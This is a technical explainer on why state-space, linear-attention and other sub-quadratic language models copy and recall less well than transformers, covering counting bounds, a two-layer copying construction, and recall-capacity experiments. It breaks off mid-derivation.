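# Where state-space and other sub-quadratic models fall short of transformers: copying, multistep reasoning and nearest-neighbour search

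## What are state-space and sub-quadratic models, and how do they save time and memory?

A large language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Most such models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer keeps a record of every token it has read and compares each new token with the whole record. This works very well, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, and the record takes up more memory as the text gets longer. A *sub-quadratic model* is any model whose total running time grows more slowly than that square. State-space models, one family of these, read text in order and carry forward a summary of constant size, so the hundred-thousandth token takes no more time or memory to process than the tenth. Mamba, the best-known state-space model, appeared in 2023.

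Models that save time and memory in this way can do much worse than transformers on some tasks even when their perplexity is similar. Perplexity, the usual measure of language models, is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is still choosing between, so lower is better. *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares several designs with 1.3 billion parameters, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens. On Wikipedia text, the transformer and Mamba, a state-space model, nearly tied, with perplexities of 16.85 and 17.06. But on FDA, a test that asks for specific facts from a document supplied in the prompt, the transformer scored 27.4 out of 100 and Mamba 6.2.

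Both kinds of model are stacks of *layers*. Each layer takes in one vector (a list of numbers) per token and passes an updated vector for each token to the next layer. *Width* is the length of those vectors, and *precision* is the number of bits used to store each number.

### Full attention and the KV cache

The operation at the heart of a transformer is full attention. A layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors: a query $q$, which encodes what to look for, a key $k$, which later tokens can match against, and a value $v$, which holds the content to return. The output at position $t$ is

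$$o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \frac{\exp(q_t^\top k_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{t}\exp(q_t^\top k_j)}\; v_i .$$

The dot product $q_t^\top k_i$ scores how well the current query matches the key of token $i$. The softmax (the exponentials and the division) turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values. Because of the exponential, a key that scores 10 points above another gets about 22,000 times its weight, so attention can single out one token among thousands.

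*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) gives an example of how a model uses keys and values. In a passage, Maya leaves her notebook in the kitchen, and a later question asks where it is. Roughly, the query at the question matches a key from the earlier sentence, and the returned value carries "kitchen". *Associative recall* means returning the value that earlier text paired with a given key, and much of the evidence on sub-quadratic models concerns it.

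Token $t$ requires $t$ comparisons, so reading $n$ tokens takes $1 + 2 + \dots + n = n(n+1)/2$ comparisons, which is of order $n^2$. A text 100 times longer takes about 10,000 times the work. While generating text, a transformer stores old keys and values in the *KV cache* so that it doesn't have to recompute them. But as Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, the cache grows in proportion to the text, and every new token still has to be compared with all the text so far.

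### Linear attention: one regrouping

Stack the queries, keys and values of all $n$ tokens as the rows of three matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, each with $n$ rows and $d$ columns. Linear attention then follows in three lines:

$$O = \mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top)\,V \quad\text{(full attention)}$$
$$O = (QK^\top)\,V \quad\text{(drop the softmax)}$$
$$O = Q\,(K^\top V) \quad\text{(regroup)}$$

The second and third lines give the same answer because moving the brackets doesn't change a matrix product, but it does change the amount of work. $QK^\top$ is an $n \times n$ table with an entry for every pair of tokens, whereas $K^\top V$ is only $d \times d$, however long the text, so the work falls from order $n^2 d$ to order $n d^2$. The softmax has to be removed because it acts on the entries of the $n \times n$ table, so the model would have to compute that table first. *Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos,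 Vyas and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method and reported speed-ups of up to 4,000 times when generating very long sequences. Its version passes queries and keys through an extra function before the dot product. Many later versions leave out both this function and the division that normalises the weights.

There is a catch. A language model must not look at tokens that come later, and as Yang and colleagues point out, the mask that enforces this rule blocks the regrouping for the sequence as a whole. The way round it is to build $K^\top V$ one token at a time:

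$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t^\top q_t .$$

$S_t$ is the *state*, a $d \times d$ matrix that replaces the KV cache. Multiplying out the second equation gives $o_t = \sum_{i \le t} (q_t^\top k_i)\, v_i$, so the model still matches queries against keys, but it weights each value by a raw dot product instead of a sharp softmax weight. Suppose all keys have length one. If the stored keys are perpendicular to one another, a query equal to one of them returns exactly its value. If two keys instead have a dot product of 0.5, a query for the first returns its value plus half of the other's. A $d$-dimensional space has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so some keys must overlap once the text has more than $d$ tokens.

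A *fixed-state model* is any model that carries a summary of constant size, called the state, from token to token. During training, such models rarely process one token at a time, because graphics processors are fast only when they work on many tokens at once. Implementations commonly split the text into chunks of 64 or 128 tokens, compare every pair of tokens within a chunk, and pass only the state between chunks.

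### The forget gate, the delta rule and Mamba

The plain recurrence can only add pairs, so it cannot remove old ones to make room for new ones. Later designs change the update in one of two ways, or both.

The *forget gate* shrinks the old state before each write:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top .$$

The network computes $\alpha_t$, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. In the gated linear attention of Yang and colleagues, each key dimension has its own $\alpha_t$. If $\alpha_t$ stays at 0.99, a stored pair drops below one per cent of its original strength within 500 tokens, so a model that has to recall something distant must learn to keep $\alpha_t$ almost exactly 1 for every token in between.

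The *delta rule* is more selective:

$$\hat v_t = S_{t-1}^\top k_t, \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, k_t\,(v_t - \hat v_t)^\top .$$

*Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which shows how to train this design at scale, explains the update as a lookup followed by a replacement. The model reads out the value stored under $k_t$, removes a fraction $\beta_t$ of it, and writes the same fraction of the new value in its place. Suppose Maya then moves the notebook to her car. Under the plain recurrence, a query for the notebook would return "kitchen" and "car" added together, but under the delta rule with $\beta_t = 1$ and a key of length one, it returns only "car". The update leaves values under perpendicular keys unchanged, whereas a single forget gate fades everything in the state equally.

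State-space models reached almost the same place from control theory. Their starting point is a system that evolves in continuous time, with a hidden state $h$ that decays at a rate $A$ while an input $x$ feeds into it. A language model needs discrete steps, so the designer picks a step size $\Delta$ and converts. The contribution of Albert Gu and Tri Dao in *Mamba* (2023) was selection: the step size, and the vectors that govern writing and reading, depend on the current token. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, write the version in its successor, Mamba-2, as

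$$\alpha_t = e^{\Delta_t A_t}, \qquad h_t = \alpha_t h_{t-1} + \Delta_t\, x_t B_t,$$

with $A_t$ negative; the output is the dot product of a third vector, $C_t$, with $h_t$. The one number $\Delta_t$ controls keeping and writing together. Take $A_t = -1$. A step of 0.01 keeps 99 per cent of the old state and writes the current token with weight 0.01, so the token barely registers. A step of 3 keeps 5 per cent and writes with weight 3, which nearly wipes the slate. Lahoti and colleagues also give the translation into the language of attention: $C$ plays the query, $B$ the key and $x$ the value. In those terms Mamba-2 is linear attention with a forget gate, one $\alpha_t$ for each parallel copy of the state. The original Mamba has a separate decay for every entry of the state, a more flexible rule but an awkward one for graphics processors, and this kept its state small.

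In all these rules, once the current token is fixed, the new state is a matrix times the old state plus a vector. This property matters for the proofs. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines its general state-space model by this property alone, leaving the gates and other details open, so a lower bound for that model also covers the particular designs. Applying several of these updates in a row gives another update of the same form, so one matrix and one vector per layer can summarise the effect of a whole block of text.

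### Three ways to save

Besides keeping a fixed-size state, a model can avoid quadratic computation with *sparse attention*, which keeps the softmax but lets each token attend to only a subset of earlier ones. In Longformer, the subset is a fixed window of recent tokens plus a few positions that stay visible throughout. In several deployed systems, the model instead picks the best-matching tokens by content. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) similarly divides the field into work that replaces softmax attention and work that keeps it but narrows what it reads.

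The third way is to approximate the $n \times n$ table of scores. Performer uses a *low-rank* approximation, the product of an $n \times r$ and an $r \times n$ matrix with $r$ much smaller than $n$, so the model never has to compute the full table. Reformer uses *hashing* to sort queries and keys into buckets, where similar vectors tend to land together, and compares only within buckets. Many of these methods run in close to linear time, but Alman and Yu (2024) note in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* that they usually lose accuracy or show speed-ups that do not seem to carry over to large inputs.

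The three ways overlap. Linear attention is also a low-rank method, because its table of scores has rank at most $d$, and hashing produces a sparse pattern of comparisons. Hybrid models combine methods directly by putting a few full-attention layers among many sub-quadratic ones.

### Memory carried forward and total running time

These designs can reduce the memory a model carries from each token to the next, the total time it takes to read the text, or both. Fixed-state models reduce both. So does sparse attention over a sliding window, because it discards whatever leaves the window. Sparse attention that selects tokens from a full KV cache saves time on each read but still stores everything. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (Zhou, 2026) adds the reverse case, a system that saves memory by storing only a short summary but spends more time because it scans the whole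 text again for each question.

The language models of Lindqvist and Orvieto have 20 layers and a width of 1,024. Each layer splits its width among 8 *heads*, parallel copies of the attention operation with 128 dimensions each. In a transformer of this shape, each token adds a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each in every layer. That makes 40,960 numbers per token, or about 82 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. The linear-attention versions instead hold eight $128 \times 128$ tables per layer, or about 2.6 million numbers across all layers. Updating and reading one table takes about as much arithmetic as 128 query–key comparisons.

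| | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| KV cache | 82 MB | 8.2 GB |
| Fixed state | 5.2 MB | 5.2 MB |
| Comparisons per head and layer, full attention | 500,500 | 5 billion |
| Equivalent work, fixed state | 128,000 | 12.8 million |

The cache becomes larger than the state after only 64 tokens. In practice, transformers shrink their caches by letting several heads share keys and values. Sharing among groups of four heads cuts the 8.2 gigabytes to about 2, but as Tan and colleagues stress, the cache still grows in proportion to the length of the text, just more slowly.

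The known limits on sub-quadratic models are limits of either memory or time. Copying a long passage is limited by memory, because a fixed-state model must hold in its state whatever it will reproduce later, and a state with a fixed number of bits can distinguish only a limited number of passages. Finding the most similar pair among $n$ documents is limited by time. Alman and Yu prove that no algorithm can do it in time that grows substantially more slowly than $n^2$ if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) holds. SETH is an unproved but widely used conjecture about how slowly logical satisfiability problems must be solved. Doubling the state would help with copying but not with finding the most similar pair, because the time limit applies even to a sub-quadratic model that stores every token it has read. *Chain of thought*, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer,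 gives the model more time but does not enlarge its state.

### What a model could compute and what training finds

Counting bits gives an upper limit on how many tokens a model can store, which can be far above the number it stores in practice. The fixed state in the example holds about 42 million bits, and a random token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries about 15, so by this count the state has room for about 2.8 million tokens. Whether the update rules let a network store and read back anywhere near that many is a question of *expressivity*, meaning what some setting of the model's weights could compute. Whether training finds such a setting is a question of *learnability*.

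If a proof shows that no setting of the weights can solve a task, no training method can solve it either. Constructing a solution by hand shows that good weights exist but leaves open whether training would find them, as Zubić and colleagues acknowledge about their own constructions. Failed training runs are the hardest to interpret, because either the architecture or the training recipe may be at fault. In *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025), Destiny Okpekpe and Antonio Orvieto found that modern recurrent models succeed at recall and copying only within a very narrow range of learning rates (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights), while transformers do not have this instability. Researchers whose earlier experiments missed that range could have mistaken a tuning failure for a limit of the architecture.

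## Why can a fixed-size state not copy a long passage when a small transformer can?

The copying task tests how much of a text a model has kept. The model reads a start marker, a string of random tokens and a copy marker, then has to write out the same string. Because the tokens are random, the model can't fill gaps by guessing what usually comes next, and a single wrong token fails the attempt. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved in *Repeat After Me* that any fixed-state model fails this task once the string holds more information than the state. They also showed how a two-layer transformer can copy much longer strings, and tested real models of both kinds.

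### The counting proof

The proof describes a fixed-state model as a finite set $S$ of possible states, a rule that turns the current state and the next token into a new state, and a rule that turns a state into an output token. The rules can be arbitrarily complicated, so the result holds for any number of weights and any amount of computation per token.

Suppose the model has just read the copy marker. Its first output token depends only on its current state. The model then reads that token back in and updates the state, so the second output token also depends only on the state at the marker, and so does every later one. Each state at the marker therefore leads to exactly one output string, and a model with $|S|$ states can write at most $|S|$ different strings. With an alphabet of $D$ symbols there are $D^L$ equally likely strings of length $L$, so

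$$\Pr[\text{correct copy}] \;\le\; \frac{|S|}{D^L}.$$

A state of $b$ bits has $2^b$ possible values. A random letter from a 26-letter alphabet carries $\log_2 26 \approx 4.7$ bits, so 300 letters need about 1,410 bits. A state of 1,400 bits is about ten bits short and can copy the string correctly at most $2^{1400}/26^{300} \approx 2^{-10.1}$ of the time, which is less than 0.1 per cent. Each missing bit halves this limit. The memory needed grows in proportion to the string's length, so 30,000 letters need about 141,000 bits.

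The bound applies to random strings. Ordinary prose is partly predictable, so a state of the same size could in principle store a longer passage of it.

### How a two-layer transformer copies

Someone copying a page by hand can find their place by checking the last few words they wrote, finding the same words in the original and writing down the word that comes next. The transformer in the construction does the same with *n-grams*, which are runs of $n$ consecutive tokens:

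1. For every position in the source, the model stores a key that encodes the $n$ tokens before that position (a *hash* of them) and a value that encodes the token at the position.
2. At each step of the copy, it forms a query from the last $n$ tokens in the same way.
3. Attention finds the key that equals the query and returns its value, which is the next token to write.

If the model is copying the string "salami" with $n = 2$ and has written "sala", it looks for the last two letters, "la", in the source. The letter after "la" is "m", so the model writes "m". With $n = 1$ the method would fail here, because "a" occurs twice and a different letter follows each time. Jelassi and colleagues describe the method as a generalisation of the *induction head*, a circuit that Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that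 the token that followed it then will come next.

The first layer has to gather the last $n$ tokens into one vector, which it does with heads that average over short windows. The first head covers only the current token, the second covers the last two tokens, the third covers the last three, and so on. Jelassi and colleagues call this windowing scheme *Hard-ALiBi*. Subtracting scaled averages isolates single tokens. For example, three times the average of the last three vectors, minus twice the average of the last two, is the vector two places back. Concatenating the recovered vectors gives the hash. The first $n$ tokens of the copy don't yet have a full n-gram behind them, so the model matches those by their distance from the start and copy markers instead.

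The second layer needs one head with no information about position. The construction represents each of the 26 letters as a unit vector of 7 numbers, chosen so that two different letters have a dot product of at most $1 - 1/7$. With $n = 5$, a key that matches the query on all five letters scores 5, and any other key scores at most 4.86. To widen this small gap, the construction multiplies all scores by about 142 before the softmax. The gap grows to about 20, so the matching position gets more than 600 million times the weight of any other. Linear attention, which has no exponential, would weight a near miss almost as heavily as the exact match.

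The method can go wrong only if some n-gram occurs twice in the source, because two keys then match the query equally well. Two given positions start the same n-gram with probability $D^{-n}$, and a string of $L$ tokens has fewer than $L^2$ pairs of positions, so

$$\Pr[\text{some n-gram repeats}] \;<\; L^2 D^{-n}.$$

For 300 random letters and $n = 4$, the bound is $90{,}000 / 456{,}976$, or about 20 per cent. For $n = 5$ it is about 0.8 per cent. Each extra token in the match divides the bound by 26, so three more tokens are enough to keep the bound as low for a string 100 times longer. The network's width grows in proportion to $n$, so it grows only with the logarithm of the string's length.

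This slow growth applies only to the weights. The KV cache still grows in proportion to the string's length, which lets a small transformer copy a long passage. By the counting proof, any model that copies exactly needs memory that grows in this way. Jelassi and colleagues point out that the transformer's memory use on this task is within logarithmic factors of the minimum possible.

Even so, a transformer with fixed width and precision is limited in what it can output. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar count to the prompt. A model that stores numbers to finite precision can distinguish only finitely many prompts of a given length, which limits how many different outputs it can write. At moderate lengths this limit leaves ample room for copying, because the output length it allows grows in proportion to the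 length of the prompt, which contains the source. But the paper also proves that every transformer has a length beyond which it can produce almost none of the possible strings, whatever the prompt. This is compatible with the n-gram construction, because its width and precision both have to increase, though very slowly, as strings get longer.

### Training models to copy

The construction shows that suitable weights exist. To test whether training finds them, Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters each on freshly generated strings of random letters. They also trained an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, with about 40 million parameters, because larger ones were hard to train.

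On strings of up to 300 letters, Mamba needed about 100 times as many examples as the transformers to learn the task, and the LSTM did not learn it at all. On strings of up to 30 letters, Mamba needed about 10 times as many examples as a transformer, and the LSTM about 100 times as many.

Scoring whole strings makes learning look more sudden than it is. A model that gets 99 per cent of letters right copies a 300-letter string perfectly only about 5 per cent of the time. When Jelassi and colleagues scored each letter separately, Mamba improved much more gradually, but it still learned far more slowly than the transformers.

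The counting bound does not explain this gap in training. The best Mamba model had 24 layers, a width of 1,024 and 32 state numbers per channel, which gives at least 786,000 numbers, or about 12.6 million bits at 16 bits each. The longest strings needed only 1,410 bits. Jelassi and colleagues caution that a model may never learn to store the whole string, even when its state has room for it.

Part of the gap comes from how training starts. In *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*, Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024) reused the training code from the copying study but changed Mamba's initial weights so that the state keeps nearly everything written to it and keys and queries are aligned. Each layer therefore begins close to plain linear attention. A small Mamba then learned to copy within a few hundred training steps, compared with tens of thousands in the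 earlier study. Mamba-2 models fitted strings of around 4,000 tokens, whereas models with the standard initial weights struggled with 1,000. The figure of 100 times more examples therefore applies to Mamba with its usual initial weights and is not an unavoidable result of having a fixed-size state.

The new initial weights helped less with *length generalisation*, which means success on strings longer than any in training. Mamba could now copy strings about twice as long as its training strings, but not much longer than that. Length generalisation had been the other large difference in the original study, where Jelassi and colleagues trained every model on strings of up to 50 letters until it copied them perfectly, then tested it on strings of up to 1,000. The accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded 50 letters.

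The transformers declined more gradually, at a rate that depended on their *positional encoding*, which is how attention accounts for the order of tokens. RoPE, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, did worst. ALiBi, which lowers the scores of distant tokens, did much better, as did a version with no positional encoding. The model with Hard-ALiBi, the windowing scheme from the construction, copied up to 1,000 letters almost perfectly, though it had trained on contexts of only 420 tokens.

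Jelassi and colleagues also tested whether the Hard-ALiBi transformer really matched n-grams. They took random strings and overwrote one n-gram in each with a copy of another from the same string, usually with a different letter after it. Duplicates of up to four letters made little difference, but accuracy dropped from five letters on. This is how a model that matches five letters at a time would behave, since a four-letter duplicate still leaves one letter to tell the two places apart. The transformer's accuracy at different lengths also closely followed that of a perfect 5-gram matcher. By the formula above, with each pair of positions counted once, such a matcher would encounter a repeated 5-gram in at most about 4 per cent of random 1,000-letter strings, which fits the transformer's nearly perfect scores at that length.

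### Repeated text

Random letters rarely repeat a five-letter sequence, but tables, code and lists of measurements very often contain repeated sequences. In a run of identical letters, the last five letters are the same at every point, so the model cannot use n-gram matching to find its place in the run or determine when to stop. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained six-layer transformers on strings of up to 2,000 letters, most of them made of long blocks of a single letter. Near the maximum length, the Hard-ALiBi version copied every random string, but only 21.5 per cent of strings with blocks averaging about 100 letters and 5.6 per cent of strings made of a single repeated letter.

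Large commercial models make similar errors. Guo and colleagues found that models including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 copy random letters almost perfectly but often write too many or too few letters when the source is a long run of the same letter. Qwen3.5 once produced 79,984 characters when asked to copy 300 b's.

In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied how repetitive the input was. They repeated a block of 4 to 10 tokens until the input was 1,000 tokens long and then flipped some tokens at random. The models copied the input less accurately when more blocks survived without a flip. Wen and colleagues also examined the attention weights of a small transformer they had trained to copy. It copied partly by matching nearby tokens, as in the n-gram construction, and partly by working out a token's position relative to the markers. Repetition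 disrupts the first method, and the second didn't work reliably on inputs longer than those in training.

A transformer can copy repetitive text if it finds tokens by position alone. Guo and colleagues construct a two-layer network that does this for every string up to a chosen length. In the first layer, each head attends to the nearest preceding marker and returns a vector rotated by an angle that depends on the marker's distance. A head with period 7 completes a full turn every 7 tokens, so its output gives the remainder when the distance is divided by 7. Together, heads with different prime periods identify the distance exactly.

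With periods 5, 7, 11 and 13, a token 100 places after the marker has remainders 0, 2, 1 and 9. No other distance below 5,005, the product of the periods, gives the same four remainders. To find the next token, the second layer adds one to each remainder and attends to the source position with remainders 1, 3, 2 and 10. The end marker also has its own position, so the model stops in the right place.

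Guo and colleagues then trained a network with these four periods on strings of up to 2,000 letters. It copied every test string up to that length, including repetitive ones, and remained nearly perfect up to 5,000 letters. Accuracy on random strings collapsed just past 5,005 letters, as expected if the network relied on remainders.

Wen and colleagues tried a different positional encoding, which gives each token a row and column number and starts a new row at every line break. If the copy begins on a new line, each copied token is a fixed number of columns from its source, however long the string is. A one-layer model with this encoding, trained on strings of up to 100 tokens, perfectly copied strings up to 1,000 times longer.

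A fixed-state model should have enough memory to copy repetitive strings. There are only 7,800 strings made of up to 300 copies of one letter, so 13 bits are enough to record which one it is. The counting bound limits fixed-state models on strings that contain a lot of information. Transformers that rely on n-gram matching have the most trouble with low-information strings like these repetitive ones.

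### A key before the text or after it

Copying requires a model to return the whole passage, but many practical tasks require only one item from it. How much the model must keep then depends on when it learns which item to return. Jelassi and colleagues tested this with an n-gram lookup, in which the model reads a string and a key, a short sequence taken from the string, and has to write the tokens that followed the key. In one version the string comes first, and in the other the key comes first.

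The models were trained on strings of up to 30 tokens and tested on longer ones. When the key came last, the transformers lost little accuracy up to 100 tokens, while Mamba and the LSTM did poorly beyond their training length. When the key came first, Mamba and the LSTM remained perfect on longer strings, matching the Hard-ALiBi transformer and beating the transformers with ALiBi or no positional encoding. A key that comes last could point to any part of the string, so the model has to keep all of it. If the key comes first, the model can remember it, ignore whatever doesn't match, and store a few tokens when the match arrives.

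Large pretrained models benefit less from seeing the question first. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) told two Mamba-2 models, with 7.3 and 8 billion parameters, whose number they would be asked for, then gave them a phone book to read. Accuracy fell as the phone book got longer, even though a ten-digit number carries only about 33 bits and the state of the 8-billion-parameter model holds about 59 million values. Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled the larger model's accuracy on long phone books.

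Yarden and colleagues trace the failure to a delay inside the network. In each layer, Mamba uses a token's own vector to compute how strongly to write that token into the state. It takes nearly ten layers for the vector to show clearly that an entry matches the requested name, and several more for this to affect the write strength. By then, the text has already passed through some of the layers that matter for storing the number. When the researchers increased the write strength for the ten digits of the right number, accuracy became nearly perfect. The state therefore had room for the answer, but the model often wrote it too weakly.

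### Tests of pretrained language models

Jelassi and colleagues also compared existing language models from two families, the Pythia transformers and the original Mamba, at sizes from about 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Both families were trained on the same text collection, the Pile, with the same tokenizer, and the Mamba models generally had slightly lower perplexity than Pythia models of similar size. The models date from 2023 and are small by current standards, but the comparison is unusually well controlled because the main difference between the families is architecture.

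The copying test used passages from C4, a large collection of web text. Each prompt contained a passage twice, followed by its first word, and the model had to complete the third copy. Even the smallest Pythia model did much better than the largest Mamba.

Shuffling the words of each passage makes it harder to predict and so harder to compress. A model that can narrow the next token down to 17 equally likely candidates needs about 4 bits to record which one appeared, while a random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes almost 16. Both Pythia and Mamba did worse on shuffled text, but the drop was larger for Mamba, and the largest Mamba model copied no 300-token string correctly. On strings of random letters, the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model was almost perfect, and the smallest Pythia again beat the largest Mamba.

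The phone-book test was closer to ordinary use. The model read a synthetic phone book in which each line gave a name and a ten-digit number, then was given one of the names and had to return its number. Once the book had 70 or more entries, the 410-million-parameter Pythia model outperformed the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba, although the digits of 70 phone numbers come to only about 2,300 bits. The gap persisted at larger scale. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) reports that a transformer with 8 billion parameters did the task almost perfectly up to 4,000 tokens, the length of its pretraining texts. Yarden and colleagues note that pure Mamba models in the same study fell well behind transformers even when the name came first.

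The last test used SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. On short paragraphs, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia and Mamba models gave answers of similar quality. As paragraphs got longer, Mamba's scores fell while Pythia's stayed about the same. This is the weakest of the four results, since the test used only 50 questions because few were available at any given length.

Jelassi and colleagues acknowledge that the larger Mamba models had enough bits in their state to hold the C4 passages. They attribute transformers' advantage to an architectural bias that makes copying easier for them to learn. Later work on linear attention also suggests that fixed-state models leave much of their state unused. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that a single layer trained to copy can reproduce roughly one token for every 30 numbers in its state. They also found that fine-tuning a pretrained linear-attention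 model on copying raised its next-token accuracy on 4,096-token passages from about 50 to 99.8 per cent, without enlarging its state.

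## How many facts can a fixed-size state look up?

If the question comes after the text, a fixed-state model has to keep all the facts in its state, because the question could be about any of them. Looking up one fact therefore requires the model to remember much more than the answer, which may be a single token. Copying a passage also requires the model to remember all of it.

### Why a one-bit answer can need a thousand bits

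Suppose a text lists 1,000 employees, records whether each has signed a form, and then asks about one of them. The answer is one bit, yes or no. Computer scientists call this the *Index* problem and analyse it with a *one-way communication argument*. The argument treats the model's state as a message from Alice, who has seen the list, to Bob, who has seen only the question:

1. Alice runs the model over the list and sends Bob the resulting state.
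2. Bob loads the state into his own copy of the model, feeds in the question and reads off the answer.
3. Bob still has the original state, so he can go back to it and ask about the next employee, and then the next. If the model always answers correctly, he ends up with the whole list.
4. There are $2^{1000}$ possible lists, and no two of them can lead to the same state. The state therefore needs at least 1,000 bits.

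The communication is one-way because Bob cannot ask Alice anything, just as the model cannot reread the text once it sees the question. If Alice knew the question in advance, she would need to send only one bit. This is why Mamba did well in Jelassi and colleagues' lookup test when the key came before the text.

Allowing some mistakes reduces the requirement. A model that answers each question correctly 90 per cent of the time still needs a state of at least $1 - h(0.1) \approx 0.53$ bits per employee, or about 530 bits in total. Here $h(\delta) = -\delta\log_2\delta - (1-\delta)\log_2(1-\delta)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an answer with error rate $\delta$ is right.

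Most facts have more than two possible values. If each of $m$ facts has one of $W$ equally likely values, and the state consists of $S$ numbers of $b$ bits each, the same reasoning gives

$$S\,b \;\ge\; m\,\big[(1-\delta)\log_2 W - h(\delta)\big].$$

*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish et al., 2026) proves that the number of bits in the state must grow in proportion to the number of facts times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The proof assumes nothing about how the model updates its state, so the bound holds whatever the gating, number of layers or training method. Zhou concludes more generally that no model can combine constant work per token, a state with a constant number of bits, and recall of a number of facts proportional to the text's length. Full attention can recall that many facts, but its work per token and its state both grow with the text.

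### Multi-query associative recall

The bound gives a minimum amount of memory. To find out how many facts real networks recall, researchers use synthetic tests of associative recall. The standard one is *multi-query associative recall* (MQAR), which Simran Arora and colleagues introduced in *Zoology* (2023). The model reads a list of key–value pairs and later meets some of the keys again, mixed with filler. After each repeated key, it has to output the value that went with it. In the notation of Koren and colleagues, with letters as keys and digits as values, a short sequence might be:

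K 4 M 9 P 1 M 7 3 K 5 P

The first six tokens are the pairs. The correct outputs are 9 at the second M, 4 at the second K and 1 at the second P, and only those three positions count towards the score. The test generates new random pairs for each sequence, so a model cannot memorise them during training. Asking several questions per sequence prevents a model from scoring well by keeping only one pair.

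### Measured capacity

Lindqvist and Orvieto ran MQAR on several kinds of linear attention with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, half of them keys and half values. With a state of 1,024 numbers, the models answered about 32 pairs correctly, even when the list was longer. Full attention solved all the same settings. States of 256 and 4,096 numbers followed the same pattern, with about $S/32$ correct pairs for a state of $S$ numbers. With a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, the models answered slightly fewer pairs correctly, about $S/36$.

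To check that state size, not network size, was responsible, Lindqvist and Orvieto held the state fixed while varying the number of parameters from 0.27 to 4.4 million, the number of heads from 1 to 16, and the shape of the table. Most results stayed close to $S/32$. The main exceptions were narrow models with the largest state and some lopsided tables split among few heads.

The rule also worked at a much larger scale. One layer of the 20-layer language models described earlier holds 131,072 numbers, so the $S/36$ rule predicts about 3,600 pairs. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained single layers of this size directly on recall, gradually increasing the number of pairs to 4,096 in a context of about 16,000 tokens. The version with the delta rule recalled 3,442 of them, and plain linear attention recalled 3,018. A transformer layer of the same width would store about 33 million numbers for a context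 that long, roughly 250 times as many as one of these layers.

The ratio for copying, about $S/30$, is nearly the same. At the largest scale, however, the update rule started to matter. All three models tested on 4,096 random tokens had the same state size, but plain linear attention reached 91 per cent next-token accuracy, gated linear attention reached 67 per cent, and a design that adds the same kind of gate to the delta rule reached 48.5 per cent. The gates in the two weaker models control each key dimension separately. Training left many of these gates too far from 1, so the models kept erasing what they had stored.

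A smaller experiment in *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) also varied the size of the state. Gated linear attention needed a larger state for each increase in the number of pairs, while full attention scored at least 99.9 per cent throughout. Plain linear attention solved only the shortest list, though it was among the best performers in Lindqvist and Orvieto's experiment. The best update rule therefore seems to depend on the setup, but in both experiments more pairs required a larger state.

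### How much of the state holds facts

The bit bound would allow the single layer to store about 150,000 values, about 44 times the 3,442 it recalled after training. At 16 bits per number, the layer holds about 2.1 million bits, and identifying one of 16,000 values takes about 14 bits.

The other results are similar when measured in bits. Recalling $S/32$ pairs with 12-bit values works out to 0.38 bits per number in the state, recalling $S/36$ pairs with 14-bit values to 0.39, and copying $S/30$ tokens of 12 bits each to 0.40. Whatever the vocabulary or task, the state stores less than half a bit of useful information in each 16-bit number. Zhou also measured recall below the information limit in all five architectures tested.

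### Recall as hashing with interference

Koren and colleagues explain the shortfall by working out how Mamba performs recall. They first studied a simplified, single-layer Mamba without gates, which is close to plain linear attention, and found that it uses its state like a hash table. A hash table converts each key into a short code that determines where the value goes.

Here the codes are vectors. A short convolution, which mixes each token with its neighbours, first combines each key with the value that follows it. The layer then adds all the pairs into one table and retrieves values from it, as linear attention does. It outputs the token whose code best matches the retrieved value.

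This only works well if the codes barely overlap. Suppose keys have codes of $d_k$ numbers and values have codes of $d_v$ numbers, so the state holds $S = d_k d_v$ numbers. Two random vectors of length one with $d$ entries typically have a dot product of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, positive or negative. The accuracy then follows in four steps:

1. The pair that matches the query adds a score of 1 to the right value.
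2. Each other pair adds noise, because its key overlaps slightly with the query and its value overlaps slightly with each candidate answer. The typical size is $1/\sqrt{d_k} \times 1/\sqrt{d_v} = 1/\sqrt{S}$.
3. The noise from $m$ pairs has random signs and partly cancels, so its typical total is $\sqrt{m/S}$.
4. The right value has to beat every other token in the vocabulary of size $V$, and the largest of $V$ random scores is about $\sqrt{2\ln V}$ times the typical one.

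The chance of a correct answer is then approximately

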